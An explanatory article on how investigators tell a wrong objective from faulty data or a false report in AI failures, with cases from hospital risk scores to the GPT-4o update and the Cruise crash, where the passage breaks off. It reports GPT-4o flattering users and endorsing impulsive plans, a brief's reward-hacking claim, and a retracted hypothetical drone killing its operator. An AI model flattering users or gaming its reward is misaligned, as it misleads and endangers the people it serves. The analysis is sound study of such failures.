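# Finding the Cause of an AI System's Failure: Wrong Objective, Faulty Data or False Report

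## What does it mean to find the cause of an AI failure?

Investigating an AI failure means finding out why a system that people relied on did harm or came close to it. The investigators may be the company that built the system, the organisation that used it, a regulator or a journalist. They take most of their vocabulary from aviation, spaceflight and medicine, and they inherit old disputes from those fields about what a "cause" is. They usually start with a harm, somebody's account of it and several competing explanations.

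In an invented case, a hospital runs a warning tool that reads each patient's pulse, temperature and blood results every hour and alerts the nurses when sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looks likely. Over one winter eleven patients develop sepsis, and the hospital's summary says the tool sent no alert for any of them. A data scientist finds that the developers had no reliable record of who had had sepsis, so they trained the tool on billing codes. Clerks entered the sepsis code mostly for patients who reached intensive care, so the tool gives low scores to people who fall ill on ordinary wards. An engineer finds that the laboratory changed its software in October. Since then the tool has received only blanks for lactate, a blood measurement that rises in sepsis, and it treats a blank as normal. A nurse opens the alert log and finds alerts for six of the eleven patients. Nobody had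 read them, and whoever wrote the summary counted them as never sent.

All of these people are right about what they found, and each would write a different cause on the form.

### The terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though definitions vary. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the word only for actual harm and calls potential harm a hazard, while NASA (2017), in an older edition of its mishap rules, also counts close calls as incidents. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024) lists several American agencies' definitions side by side. In the Air Force's own rules, an incident is damage or injury too slight to report as a mishap. The broader definition is more useful for finding causes because near misses have causes too.

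A root cause is a condition whose repair would have prevented the failure and would prevent others like it. A contributing cause made the failure more likely or worse but was not enough to cause it on its own. NASA counts only organisational factors, such as budgets, policies and management decisions, as root causes. Under that definition, the blank lactate field could not be a root cause, but the hospital's habit of changing software without telling anyone could be.

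The first of the three rival explanations, misspecification, is that people built, trained or instructed the system to pursue something other than what its makers or users wanted. The second, a data fault, is that the system's training data or the inputs it received in use were wrong, missing, outdated or unrepresentative. The third, misreporting, is that the account of the failure is false or incomplete, whether it comes from the press, a company, a user or the system itself.

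How a system is built and put to use determines where each of these can enter. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers choose examples, a label that the model should predict for each one, and a score for how far off the predictions are. Training automatically adjusts the numbers to improve that score. Nobody writes down the resulting rule or can simply read it off the numbers. The language models behind chat assistants first learn to predict the next piece of text, then train further on examples of good answers or on ratings of answers. Whoever puts them to use adds written instructions. Deployment connects the finished model to live inputs and to the people or machines that act on its outputs. An agent is a model that can also take steps itself, such as running commands or sending messages.

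Software keeps records as it runs. A log for the hospital tool might hold the inputs, the score, the time and the version of the model. For an agent, the main record is the transcript, which shows what the agent read, wrote and did during a run. It may include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. Misspecification occurs in the label, the score or the instructions, and data faults occur in the examples or the live feed. Misreporting comes later, when someone describes what happened from the records or from memory.

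### Where the explanations overlap

The billing code fits two of these categories, data fault and misspecification. Every entry in the developers' table may accurately record what the hospital billed, so in one sense the data contain no errors. But they are the wrong data for sepsis, and a tool trained on them has the wrong objective because it predicts bills. Developers who see this as a data fault will look for better records, and those who see it as misspecification will reconsider what they wanted the tool to predict, but either way they end up replacing the label.

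Real cases show the same ambiguity. Chanda and Banerjee (2022), in *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures*, discuss a hiring tool that Amazon built and then dropped because it consistently rated women's CVs below men's. They classify the failure as one of unrepresentative training data, since most of Amazon's software engineers were men, and suggest that the bias might not have arisen if the numbers of men and women had been roughly equal. But they also say the tool probably looked for applicants who resembled the company's best current engineers. That objective is questionable whatever the proportion of men to women, so someone else could fairly classify the failure as misspecification.

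Their sorting procedure settles such cases by convention. It has 28 factors, divided among input, processing and output, and they consider processing errors only after ruling out input errors. A failure that involves both is therefore recorded as an input error. This is a reasonable way to keep a catalogue tidy, but a count of causes made this way will be biased towards data errors.

Misreporting overlaps with the other two causes differently, because it reduces what they have to explain. They have nothing to explain if the report is wholly false, and only the true part if it is partly false. In the hospital case, the log shows that misreporting accounts for six patients, which leaves five to explain.

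### What happened, what caused it, and who is to blame

A crash in Las Vegas, which Chanda and Banerjee also describe, shows how easily people answer one of these questions in place of another. A driverless shuttle stopped for a delivery truck that was reversing across its path, but it stopped too close and did not sound its horn, and the truck's wheel clipped its fender. Police fined the truck driver on the spot. Investigators later learned that the driver had seen the shuttle, assumed it would keep a reasonable distance, and turned to watch a pedestrian. They also learned that the shuttle's attendant could not get at the manual controller, because the operator's policy was to lock it in a storage compartment during rides.

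The fine assigned blame before anyone had done much work to find the cause. It may have been fair, but it would not have prevented the same failure with the next truck.

Safety investigators try to avoid assigning blame because they need witnesses to talk. NASA has its interviewers read out a statement that the purpose is to find causes and prevent similar mishaps, not to place blame or settle legal liability. In medicine, *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention* gives the goal as learning what happened, why, and how to stop it happening again. But investigations are never completely separate from blame. Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) point out in *The problem with root cause analysis* that staff can see disciplinary and legal proceedings carrying on around a hospital's "no-blame" inquiry, and that where investigators find blatant neglect, it would be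 wrong to leave accountability out.

Of the rival explanations, misreporting concerns what happened, while misspecification and data faults concern why it happened. The nurse should therefore check the alert log before the data scientist and the engineer debate the cause.

### The counterfactual test

The usual test for a cause is whether fixing it alone would have prevented the failure. NASA uses this test in its definitions. A proximate cause is something present just before the mishap whose removal would have prevented it, and a contributing factor is something whose removal alone would not have prevented it.

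Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, give the test a mathematical form for faults in cloud computing, where many components feed into one another. Write φ = 1 when a component behaves abnormally and φ = 0 when it behaves as usual. Component *j* is the root cause of a failure at component *n* if two conditions hold:

- Anomaly: φ(*j*) = 1, while φ = 0 for every component that feeds directly into *j*.
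- Fix: had *j* taken its usual value, φ(*n*) would have been 0.

The anomaly condition keeps investigators from blaming a component that only passed on a fault from another component. The fix condition is the counterfactual test, and it is harder to check because nobody can observe what would have happened after a repair. Investigators have to estimate it from a model of how the parts affect each other, fitted mostly to data from ordinary days. Nagalapatti and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the standard estimate, and this limit rises as conditions during the failure move further from normal. They get a tighter limit by querying the fitted model only under ordinary conditions, provided that the system's random variation is small. So even when investigators know how a computer system's parts are connected, they can only estimate whether a fix would have prevented the failure,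 and the estimate tends to be least accurate for the most unusual failures.

The test also fails in a way that better estimates cannot fix. Suppose the hospital tool sends an alert at a score of 60, and a sound version would have given 80 to each of the five patients the tool really did miss.

Suppose the bad label lowers the score by 30 points and the blank lactate lowers it by another 30. Either fault alone brings the score down to 50, which is below the line, so the tool would still miss the patient if only the label or only the lactate feed were repaired. Neither fault passes the test, so both are contributing factors by NASA's definitions, which absurdly leaves the failure with no proximate cause.

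Now suppose each fault takes off only 15 points. Either fault alone leaves 65, which still triggers an alert, but both together leave 50, which doesn't. Repairing either one would have restored the alert, so both pass the test, and it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. In *The Field Guide*, a handbook on human error, Dekker (2017) holds that accidents generally happen in this way, through factors "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". The Las Vegas crash looks like an example, because sounding the horn, stopping earlier, keeping the controller within reach or watching the shuttle would each probably have prevented it.

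One response is to try repairs in combination. Nagalapatti and colleagues do this when they suspect several root causes, then divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the difference each repair makes over all the combinations to which it could be added. In the simplest version, a set of repairs scores 1 if the alert goes out and 0 if it does not. With the 30-point faults, the alert goes out only after the second repair, so each repair gets 1 in one order and 0 in the other, an average of ½. With the 15-point faults, the first repair is enough, and the average is again ½. An irrelevant repair gets 0 in both cases, which is useful. But the shares don't show whether the hospital must fix both faults, as in the first case, or could fix either one, as in the second.

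Their method also assumes that no path leading to the failure contains more than one root cause. That assumption is doubtful in AI development, because labeling, training and deployment happen in sequence. If the labels are bad, a separate mistake in training comes after something already abnormal, so the anomaly condition can exclude the training mistake as a root cause.

When many causes pass the test, people settle on one or two, with predictable biases, according to Miller (2018) in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of research on how humans explain things. He also finds that explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of some particular other thing. Much of the disagreement that looks factual arises because people have different comparisons in mind. For example, the billing codes explain why the tool missed patients on the wards but caught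 those bound for intensive care. They can't explain why it missed patients here when the same product worked better at the hospital across town, since both hospitals have them. The lactate feed can explain that difference.

### Reasoning back from the facts

Investigators reach their candidate causes by abduction, reasoning from observed facts to the hypothesis that would best explain them. The idea goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and Gilbert Harman gave it its other name, "inference to the best explanation", in 1965. *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* (Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller, 2020) describes the standard pattern, in which a hypothesis is probably true if it would explain the facts and no other hypothesis explains them as well. The paper adds that Peirce had in mind a longer process, in which the investigator starts from a surprise and keeps testing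 the preferred hypothesis after choosing it.

The conclusion can be false even when all the facts are right. "No other hypothesis" can only mean none that anyone thought of. For example, an engineer who never heard about the billing codes will find the lactate feed a very good explanation. "Best" is also vague, and explanatory coherence, a measure of how well hypotheses and facts fit together, is one attempt to make it exact.

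### Stopping at one convenient cause

Hospitals adopted root-cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the main complaint against it is that it stops too soon. Peerally and colleagues first criticise the name, because it suggests that there is a single root cause to find. They write that local staff run the inquiries to a deadline (60 days in the UK, 45 in the US) and may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out whatever the organisation feels unable to change. The most popular shortcut is the "5 whys", in which the team asks "why?" five times in a row. It is among the most widely taught techniques in healthcare, but Card (2016) writes in *The problem with '5 whys'* that its popularity is not based on any evidence that it works.

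In one of their cases, a surgical team put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a routine cataract operation. The inquiry found that an assistant had brought a second, wrong lens into the room and that the double check had failed. Among other measures, the hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility for selecting the lens. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

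The stray lens passes the counterfactual test for the first operation, but it fails the other half of the definition of a root cause, that repairing it should prevent similar failures. The recurrence doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong, though, because hospitals often do not carry out the repairs their inquiries recommend. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommendations.

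Some critics would drop the term "root cause". James Bagian, a former astronaut and physician, said in 2010 that "there isn't a root cause. It's a bad term". *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020), which quotes him, identified 180 causes behind eight mishaps, from 8 for a pressure surge at the first Shuttle launch to 34 for the Apollo 1 fire. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, a workshop report that applies aviation's methods to computer security, argues that aviation has engineered out its single points of failure, so any accident that still happens needs several things to go wrong, which would explain such numbers. That argument may not fully apply to AI, because a tool with no second check behind it can still fail from a single fault, and then a single root cause is the correct answer.

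Investigators can respond by recording the whole chain of causes. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, call looking for a single cause "root cause seduction" and review the alternatives. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has its hospitals draw cause-and-effect diagrams in which every human error must have a preceding cause. AcciMap places each factor on one of several levels, from government down to equipment, and links the factors with arrows. CAST, which treats accidents as failures of control, maps who was supposed to control what and what information reached them. It can therefore represent loops as well as chains. For example, a bad procedure produces errors on the ward, but staff do not report them, so managers never learn that the procedure is bad.

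In the comparisons that Wong and Pawlicki cite, CAST yielded more causal factors than root-cause analysis did, though users found its diagrams hard to draw. The additional factors are an improvement only if they actually contributed to the failure. Each arrow on such a diagram is a separate counterfactual claim that needs its own evidence.

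## How do investigators tell a wrong objective from wrong data?

A wrong objective and faulty data can produce the same bad output, so investigators tell them apart by asking what would happen if the data were correct. If the objective is wrong, the errors should persist even with correct data, and they should appear wherever the proxy, the quantity developers trained the system to predict or maximise, differs from what people wanted. Errors caused by faulty data should appear only in cases the bad records affect, and should stop once someone corrects those records.

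A little algebra shows why. Write *Y* for the real outcome, *Y′* for the proxy and *f* for the system's prediction. Then

*f* − *Y* = (*f* − *Y′*) + (*Y′* − *Y*)

The first bracket is the system's error in predicting its proxy, and the second is the difference between the proxy and the goal. Missing or outdated inputs increase the first bracket. Cleaner inputs and better training can reduce it, but not the second. In the invented hospital, *Y* is whether a patient has sepsis and *Y′* is whether the hospital billed for it. With the lactate readings restored, the tool would predict bills better but would still give low scores to ward patients whose sepsis the hospital didn't bill for.

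Labels are harder. If clerks had merely mistyped sepsis codes at random, those mistakes would sit in the second bracket too, although most people would call them a data fault. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove a result that helps to tell the two apart. If the proxy differs from the real outcome only by independent random noise, giving the model more information will in general improve its predictions of the real outcome. If the difference is systematic, more information can make them worse. Suppose a model already uses inputs *X* and its predictions would be linear in an extra input *Z*. Leaving *Z* out improves predictions of the real outcome whenever these two averages have opposite signs, or the first is zero:

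E[Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)] and E[Cov(*Y′*, *Z* | *X*)]

Adding an input *Z* does harm if, among people who are otherwise alike, *Z* goes up with the proxy and down with the goal. The paper's example uses arrests as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same arrest record, but one lives where police patrol heavily. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests and worsens the prediction of crime. So if adding inputs makes a model worse at the real task, that is evidence of a wrong target. A small training set can cause the same symptom, so the comparison needs plenty of data. The test also requires measurements of the real outcome for at least some people.

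### The algorithm that predicted cost

The classic case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients. Outsiders seldom get this information.

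The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, or about 100,000 patient-years. The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

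At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores, so the gap was not caused by how doctors record diagnoses. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the gap closed, the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

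Faulty data could have explained the gap in health between Black and White patients with the same score. Claims for Black patients might have been incomplete, or the model might have fitted Black patients badly because there were fewer of them. Either fault should have made the algorithm misjudge Black patients' costs, but it hardly did. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The gap therefore had to come from using cost to stand in for health, and cleaner cost data would not have helped. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, which the researchers link to barriers to getting care and to how the health system treats Black patients. They conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

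The researchers then ran a relabelling test, training three new models in the same way on the same patients and changing only the label. They looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
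| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

This is about as close as anyone gets to actually running the counterfactual test, since only one condition changed. The Black share nearly doubled, while the three models differed much less in how well they predicted costs or illness.

The new cost model was only a stand-in for the commercial one, but the manufacturer soon addressed this limitation by repeating the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with a mix of health and cost, while keeping the same inputs and training process, cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. Some gap was to be expected because cost was still part of the label.

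Doctors could have compensated for the flawed scores but mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health. Weak human review therefore contributed to the failure, but the label was the root cause.

### What later work added

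The original team released a synthetic copy of the data that imitates its statistical patterns without containing real patients' records. Other researchers have been reanalysing it since.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used it to check their theorem. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year and enrolled more Black patients, as expected when the target is wrong.

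Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, close to the 1.36 observed. But when they sorted patients into five groups using factors that predict illness, the score was too low by 0.78 conditions in the sickest group and too high in the other four. Almost half of the Black patients' records fell in the sickest group, compared with a third of the White patients'. So part of the racial gap arose because the score underrated very sick people of both races. The rest arose within the groups. In the sickest group, the score underrated Black patients by 0.61 conditions more than White patients.

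They also trained two models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from cost to health reduced the overall Black–White gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model also overestimated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, an error the health model lacked. The commercial score showed much less of this error (0.11), so the larger figure does not describe the deployed product. Still, a wrong objective should cause errors wherever cost and illness diverge, and there is no reason to expect them to diverge only by race.

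*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reports that cost misclassifies need at substantially different rates for people who were in the programme and people who were not. Joining the programme can change both a person's spending and their health, so past records may partly reflect the programme's effects. Obermeyer and colleagues had checked their health measures for a large effect of this kind and ruled it out, so their diagnosis still holds. An investigator studying a more effective programme could not assume that the effect was small.

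The failure has no agreed name. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) treats it as a mismatch between target and proxy and argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the remedy as changing "the data we feed the algorithm". Misspecification seems the better name, because the cost records were accurate and the developers chose to predict them. As with the billing codes, the repair is the same whichever name is used.

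Investigators could identify that repair with the relabelling test only because the hospital had health records to compare with the costs. Modenesi and colleagues point out that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome. The health records needn't be extensive, though. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for identifying the least biased label, and its test on this data used 1,024 patients, 3% of the total.

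### The GPT-4o update

Developers of chat assistants cannot directly measure what a user needs, so they rely on proxies throughout. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In one user-reported exchange collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

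OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, gave a fuller explanation. Several reward signals rate the model's answers during training, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also listed changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, OpenAI said, but "may have played a part" in combination. It called all this an early assessment.

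The clicks resemble the medical costs. They are probably accurate records of what people clicked. If the objective was wrong, failures should appear where a response that pleases someone now doesn't help them later. The examples that users posted fit that well, though people post the striking ones. The pre-launch tests also fit, because approval held up while something else got worse. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old, the people who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. An example of a data fault would be clicks that came from an unusual minority of users. In that case, feedback from a representative sample should remove the problem. OpenAI reported no such comparison.

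OpenAI reported very few measurements. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and published no before-and-after score. The best evidence is the rollback, which suggests that something in the update was responsible but doesn't show which part, because OpenAI removed everything at once. The three changes it named make eight possible combinations to train and compare, and OpenAI published results for none of them.

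Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, gave a rival explanation on X, where he wrote that the update had launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI said that Sunday's change to the system prompt mitigated much of the harm. That improvement fits either explanation, because a new instruction can correct a faulty one or suppress a tendency that came from training. The failure counts as misspecification in both cases, but the first calls for rewriting the system message and the second for retraining the model.

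Outsiders could check almost none of this. Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked how the update scored on the company's own safety measures, what score it needed for release, and what testing showed that the fixes worked. But its brief claims more than its evidence supports. The brief describes the episode as reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited its feedback mechanism to win approval, and drops the "may have" from OpenAI's account. It also mentions earlier cuts to safety staff and testing time alongside the update, but the only connection it gives is their timing.

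### Arrests after a facial recognition match

In policing, a failure may also come from how people used the system's output. In a facial recognition search, an officer takes a still from a video, and software compares the face with a database of photographs and returns the most similar ones. Detectives are supposed to treat a match as a lead and find independent evidence before they arrest anyone.

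In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Software had matched a grainy still from the shop's security video to an old driver's licence photo of Williams. Police then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, and the contractor picked out Williams. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he did not commit.

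The algorithm is one possible cause. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that facial recognition performs worse on the faces of women and Black people. If that was the cause here, the software should have made the same mistake with a sharp picture of the thief, and such mistakes should be more common for Black people across many searches, a pattern that one arrest can't show. If the still was the cause, a sharper picture should have removed Williams from the results, and other companies' software should also have performed poorly on the same still. The obvious way to tell the two causes apart is to rerun the search with different pictures and different software.

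But even a perfect search would not have made the arrest safe. Software that returns the most similar faces will return somebody even if the thief's photo isn't in the database, and then every candidate is innocent. The photo line-up added little, because the software had chosen Williams for looking like the man in the video, and the contractor was also judging only from the video. Requiring independent evidence would have prevented this arrest whichever fault produced the match, and would prevent others like it, so the lack of corroboration is the root cause. The bad match is a contributing cause that explains why police arrested Williams and not someone else. The 2024 settlement of Williams's lawsuit reflects this by barring Detroit police from arresting people based only on a facial recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

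### The Minab strike

In February 2026 an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Santoro (2026) reports in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, that a preliminary military investigation traced the strike to outdated targeting data. A Defense Intelligence Agency database had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade.

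Santoro calls this a failure of information rather than of the system itself, arguing that a person given the same database would choose the same target. That comparison is a good test for a fault specific to software, but it does not clear the rest of the process. The neighbouring compound's security posts had been removed years earlier and the school was the only facility still operating there, so someone who checked the site as well as the database could have found the mistake. Correcting the entry and checking the site each pass the counterfactual test, much like the two 15-point faults in the hospital.

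AI's role in the strike is disputed. Santoro describes one group of commentators who question the use of AI in lethal targeting and another who blame verification procedures that are not inherently related to AI. The article states that "the system processed it faithfully", but it names no system and cites no evidence that software selected or checked the target. The data fault has reasonable support, pending a final investigation, but it remains unproven that the strike was an AI failure at all.

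Santoro's second example shows how easily people blame the data by default. Epic Systems' sepsis model missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine, a hospital system, and Santoro attributes this to incomplete and inconsistently coded health records. That may be right, but the article reports no results from running the model on complete records, and a badly chosen label could have caused the same misses. Substitution is also less convincing here, since a clinician can go and look at the patient.

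### Causal maps of a system

When a system worked last month and doesn't now, investigators have something extra to go on. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, propose drawing the system as a network of causes and effects and using it to trace a distribution shift, a change in the statistical pattern of the data between two periods. Their example is a company that predicts which customers will leave and sends them offers. The map contains three sorts of variable:

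- Data variables are the outputs of each processing step, such as a customer's activity count or risk score.
- Modulators are settings and conditions that affect a step, such as the model version or how fresh the data are.
- Random variables are facts about the world, such as how active customers really are, which the company sees only through its data.

Each variable *X* depends on its direct causes through a mechanism, P(*X* | causes). Suppose recorded activity falls. If the company has more young customers than before and P(activity | age) is unchanged, the system has correctly recorded a real change in its customers. If the age mix is the same, P(activity | age) must have changed, perhaps because an overnight job failed and filled the table with blanks. An algorithm swaps old mechanisms for new ones in various combinations and uses Shapley values to calculate how much each change contributed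 to the shift.

Investigators then use the credit to answer three questions. They first ask which subsystem the shift came from, which tells them which team to call. Next they ask which component inside that subsystem changed. If the credit goes to a modulator, the fault is in the software or data processing, and they can stop. If it goes to the first data to enter the system, the cause could be inside or outside the system, so they ask whether a known change in the world explains the shift. Sometimes none does, and the procedure ends in "cannot determine", which ordinary incident forms could offer as an answer more often.

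This method suits the case of the blank lactate field well because the patients were no healthier and the laboratory's software version, a modulator, changed just when the readings vanished. If the software version had not been on the map, the method would have assigned the credit to the lactate readings themselves, and the engineer would have had to search for the cause by hand.

The method is still a proposal. Leest and colleagues want controlled experiments and trials in working companies, and the method needs far more detailed records than most systems keep. Because it looks for change, it can also miss an objective that was wrong from the start. The health-cost algorithm had such an objective, so it could have run for years without setting off an alert. The Minab case poses the opposite problem, because the record was not updated when the world changed. A map would catch that only if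 it included the date when someone last verified the entry.

Tracing gets harder when several AI models feed into each other. Chowdhury and D’Souza (2026), in *SETA*, alter an input in a way that should not affect the answer, for example by adding fog to a picture, and note which components change their output. They warn against simply blaming the first component that fails its check, because an earlier one may have passed along an error too subtle for its own check to catch. They count instead:

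FC = (failed runs in which the component deviated) ÷ (all failed runs)

Suppose a face-matching system fails in 100 runs, and the part that finds the face deviates in 90 of them while the part that compares faces deviates in 60. Their scores are 0.9 and 0.6, which assigns 60% of the blame to the first part and 40% to the second. But a sound comparison model will also deviate if it receives a badly cropped face. The score measures how often a component deviates when the system fails, so investigators would still have to repair that component to learn whether it was the cause.

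### What decided each case

Only the health-cost case was settled by experiment. The researchers changed only the label and compared the results with a measure of real need, and most of the gap disappeared. The deciding evidence at Minab was a single wrong entry, according to the military's own preliminary account, and AI's role is still unknown. The GPT-4o update very probably had a wrong objective, but outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal, the other training changes and the system message each contributed until OpenAI publishes separate results for them. In Williams's case, corroboration was clearly missing, but it is still unclear how much the software and the grainy still image each contributed to the false match. Detroit could fix its arrest policy without knowing this, but a company would need to know it to decide whether to replace the software.

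## How far can a report of an AI failure be trusted?

A report that an AI system failed can itself be wrong, so investigators should test it as they would a suspect label or data feed. If the failure happened as described, there should be evidence that didn't come from the person describing it, such as logs, video, or complaints from people who never spoke to each other. If it didn't happen that way, the records should contradict the account, or investigators who trace the account to its source should find only someone's retelling.

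A report of an AI failure can describe an event that never happened or give the wrong cause for one that did. It may also be incomplete because an interested party left something out. Investigators can also wrongly dismiss a true report. AI systems give false accounts of their own failures too, but the cases below involve people and institutions.

### Failures that never happened

For more than thirty years, lecturers and textbook writers have told a story about a neural network, the type of model behind most modern AI, that the US Army hoped would find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the researchers' photographs perfectly but failed on new ones. The tanks had been photographed on sunny days and the empty woods on cloudy days, so it had learned to recognise the weather. If the story is true, it would be a clear example of a data fault.

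*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions of the story, concludes that it probably never happened. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and which clue revealed the tanks, such as clouds, shadows, the time of day or how somebody developed the film. These differences prove little, since people garble true stories too. The citations are better evidence, because for a true story they should lead back to someone who was there. These stop in the early 1990s with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who gave no source. *Detecting Tanks* points out that Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in one text and told it as fact in another.

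The real project behind the story was a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, which Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall built in the early 1960s. Neither their 1964 paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention a failure, and Kanal recalled that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The detail about the weather may have come from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist whose email appears in *Machine Learning and Unintended Consequences*. Fredkin remembered attending a talk on tank detection about fifty years earlier and objecting that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He did not say that anyone had checked. The essay suggests that people turned a possible flaw into an actual one as they repeated his objection.

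This account of the origin depends on one person's memory of a remark made half a century earlier. The lack of records is less telling because the Army was secretive. But a 1962 study by Kanal's team describes an image-processing step that removes overall brightness, which would have made the supposed mistake harder to make.

In 2023 a hypothetical case was quickly reported as a real event. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference in May about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. In The Irish Times' version, *AI controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023), an operator sometimes told the drone not to fire, so it killed the operator. This would have been misspecification, because the scoring rewarded destroying targets without making obedience worth more.

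The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, posted a summary of the talk. Press reports followed, and then a retraction, according to South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator*. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that on 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An update to The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* includes Hamilton's statement that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, even in simulation.

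The journalists' only witness was Hamilton, whose job made him believable. He also made the retraction, and the Air Force, which complained in Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* of remarks "taken out of context", had an obvious interest in it. So the retraction doesn't prove that nobody ran such a simulation, but it removes the only evidence that somebody did. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible. He may be right, but a prediction about what a drone with a badly designed scoring system would do isn't evidence of an actual incident.

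### One crash, two misleading accounts

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian with a Nissan, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The first news stories wrongly blamed Cruise's autonomous taxi for the initial collision, in which a Nissan hit a woman. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its handling of the crash. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, traces the mistake partly to a fire department news release that described a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and left out the Nissan. Cruise knew within minutes that the Nissan had hit her because the taxi had sent back a 14-second video of the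 collision.

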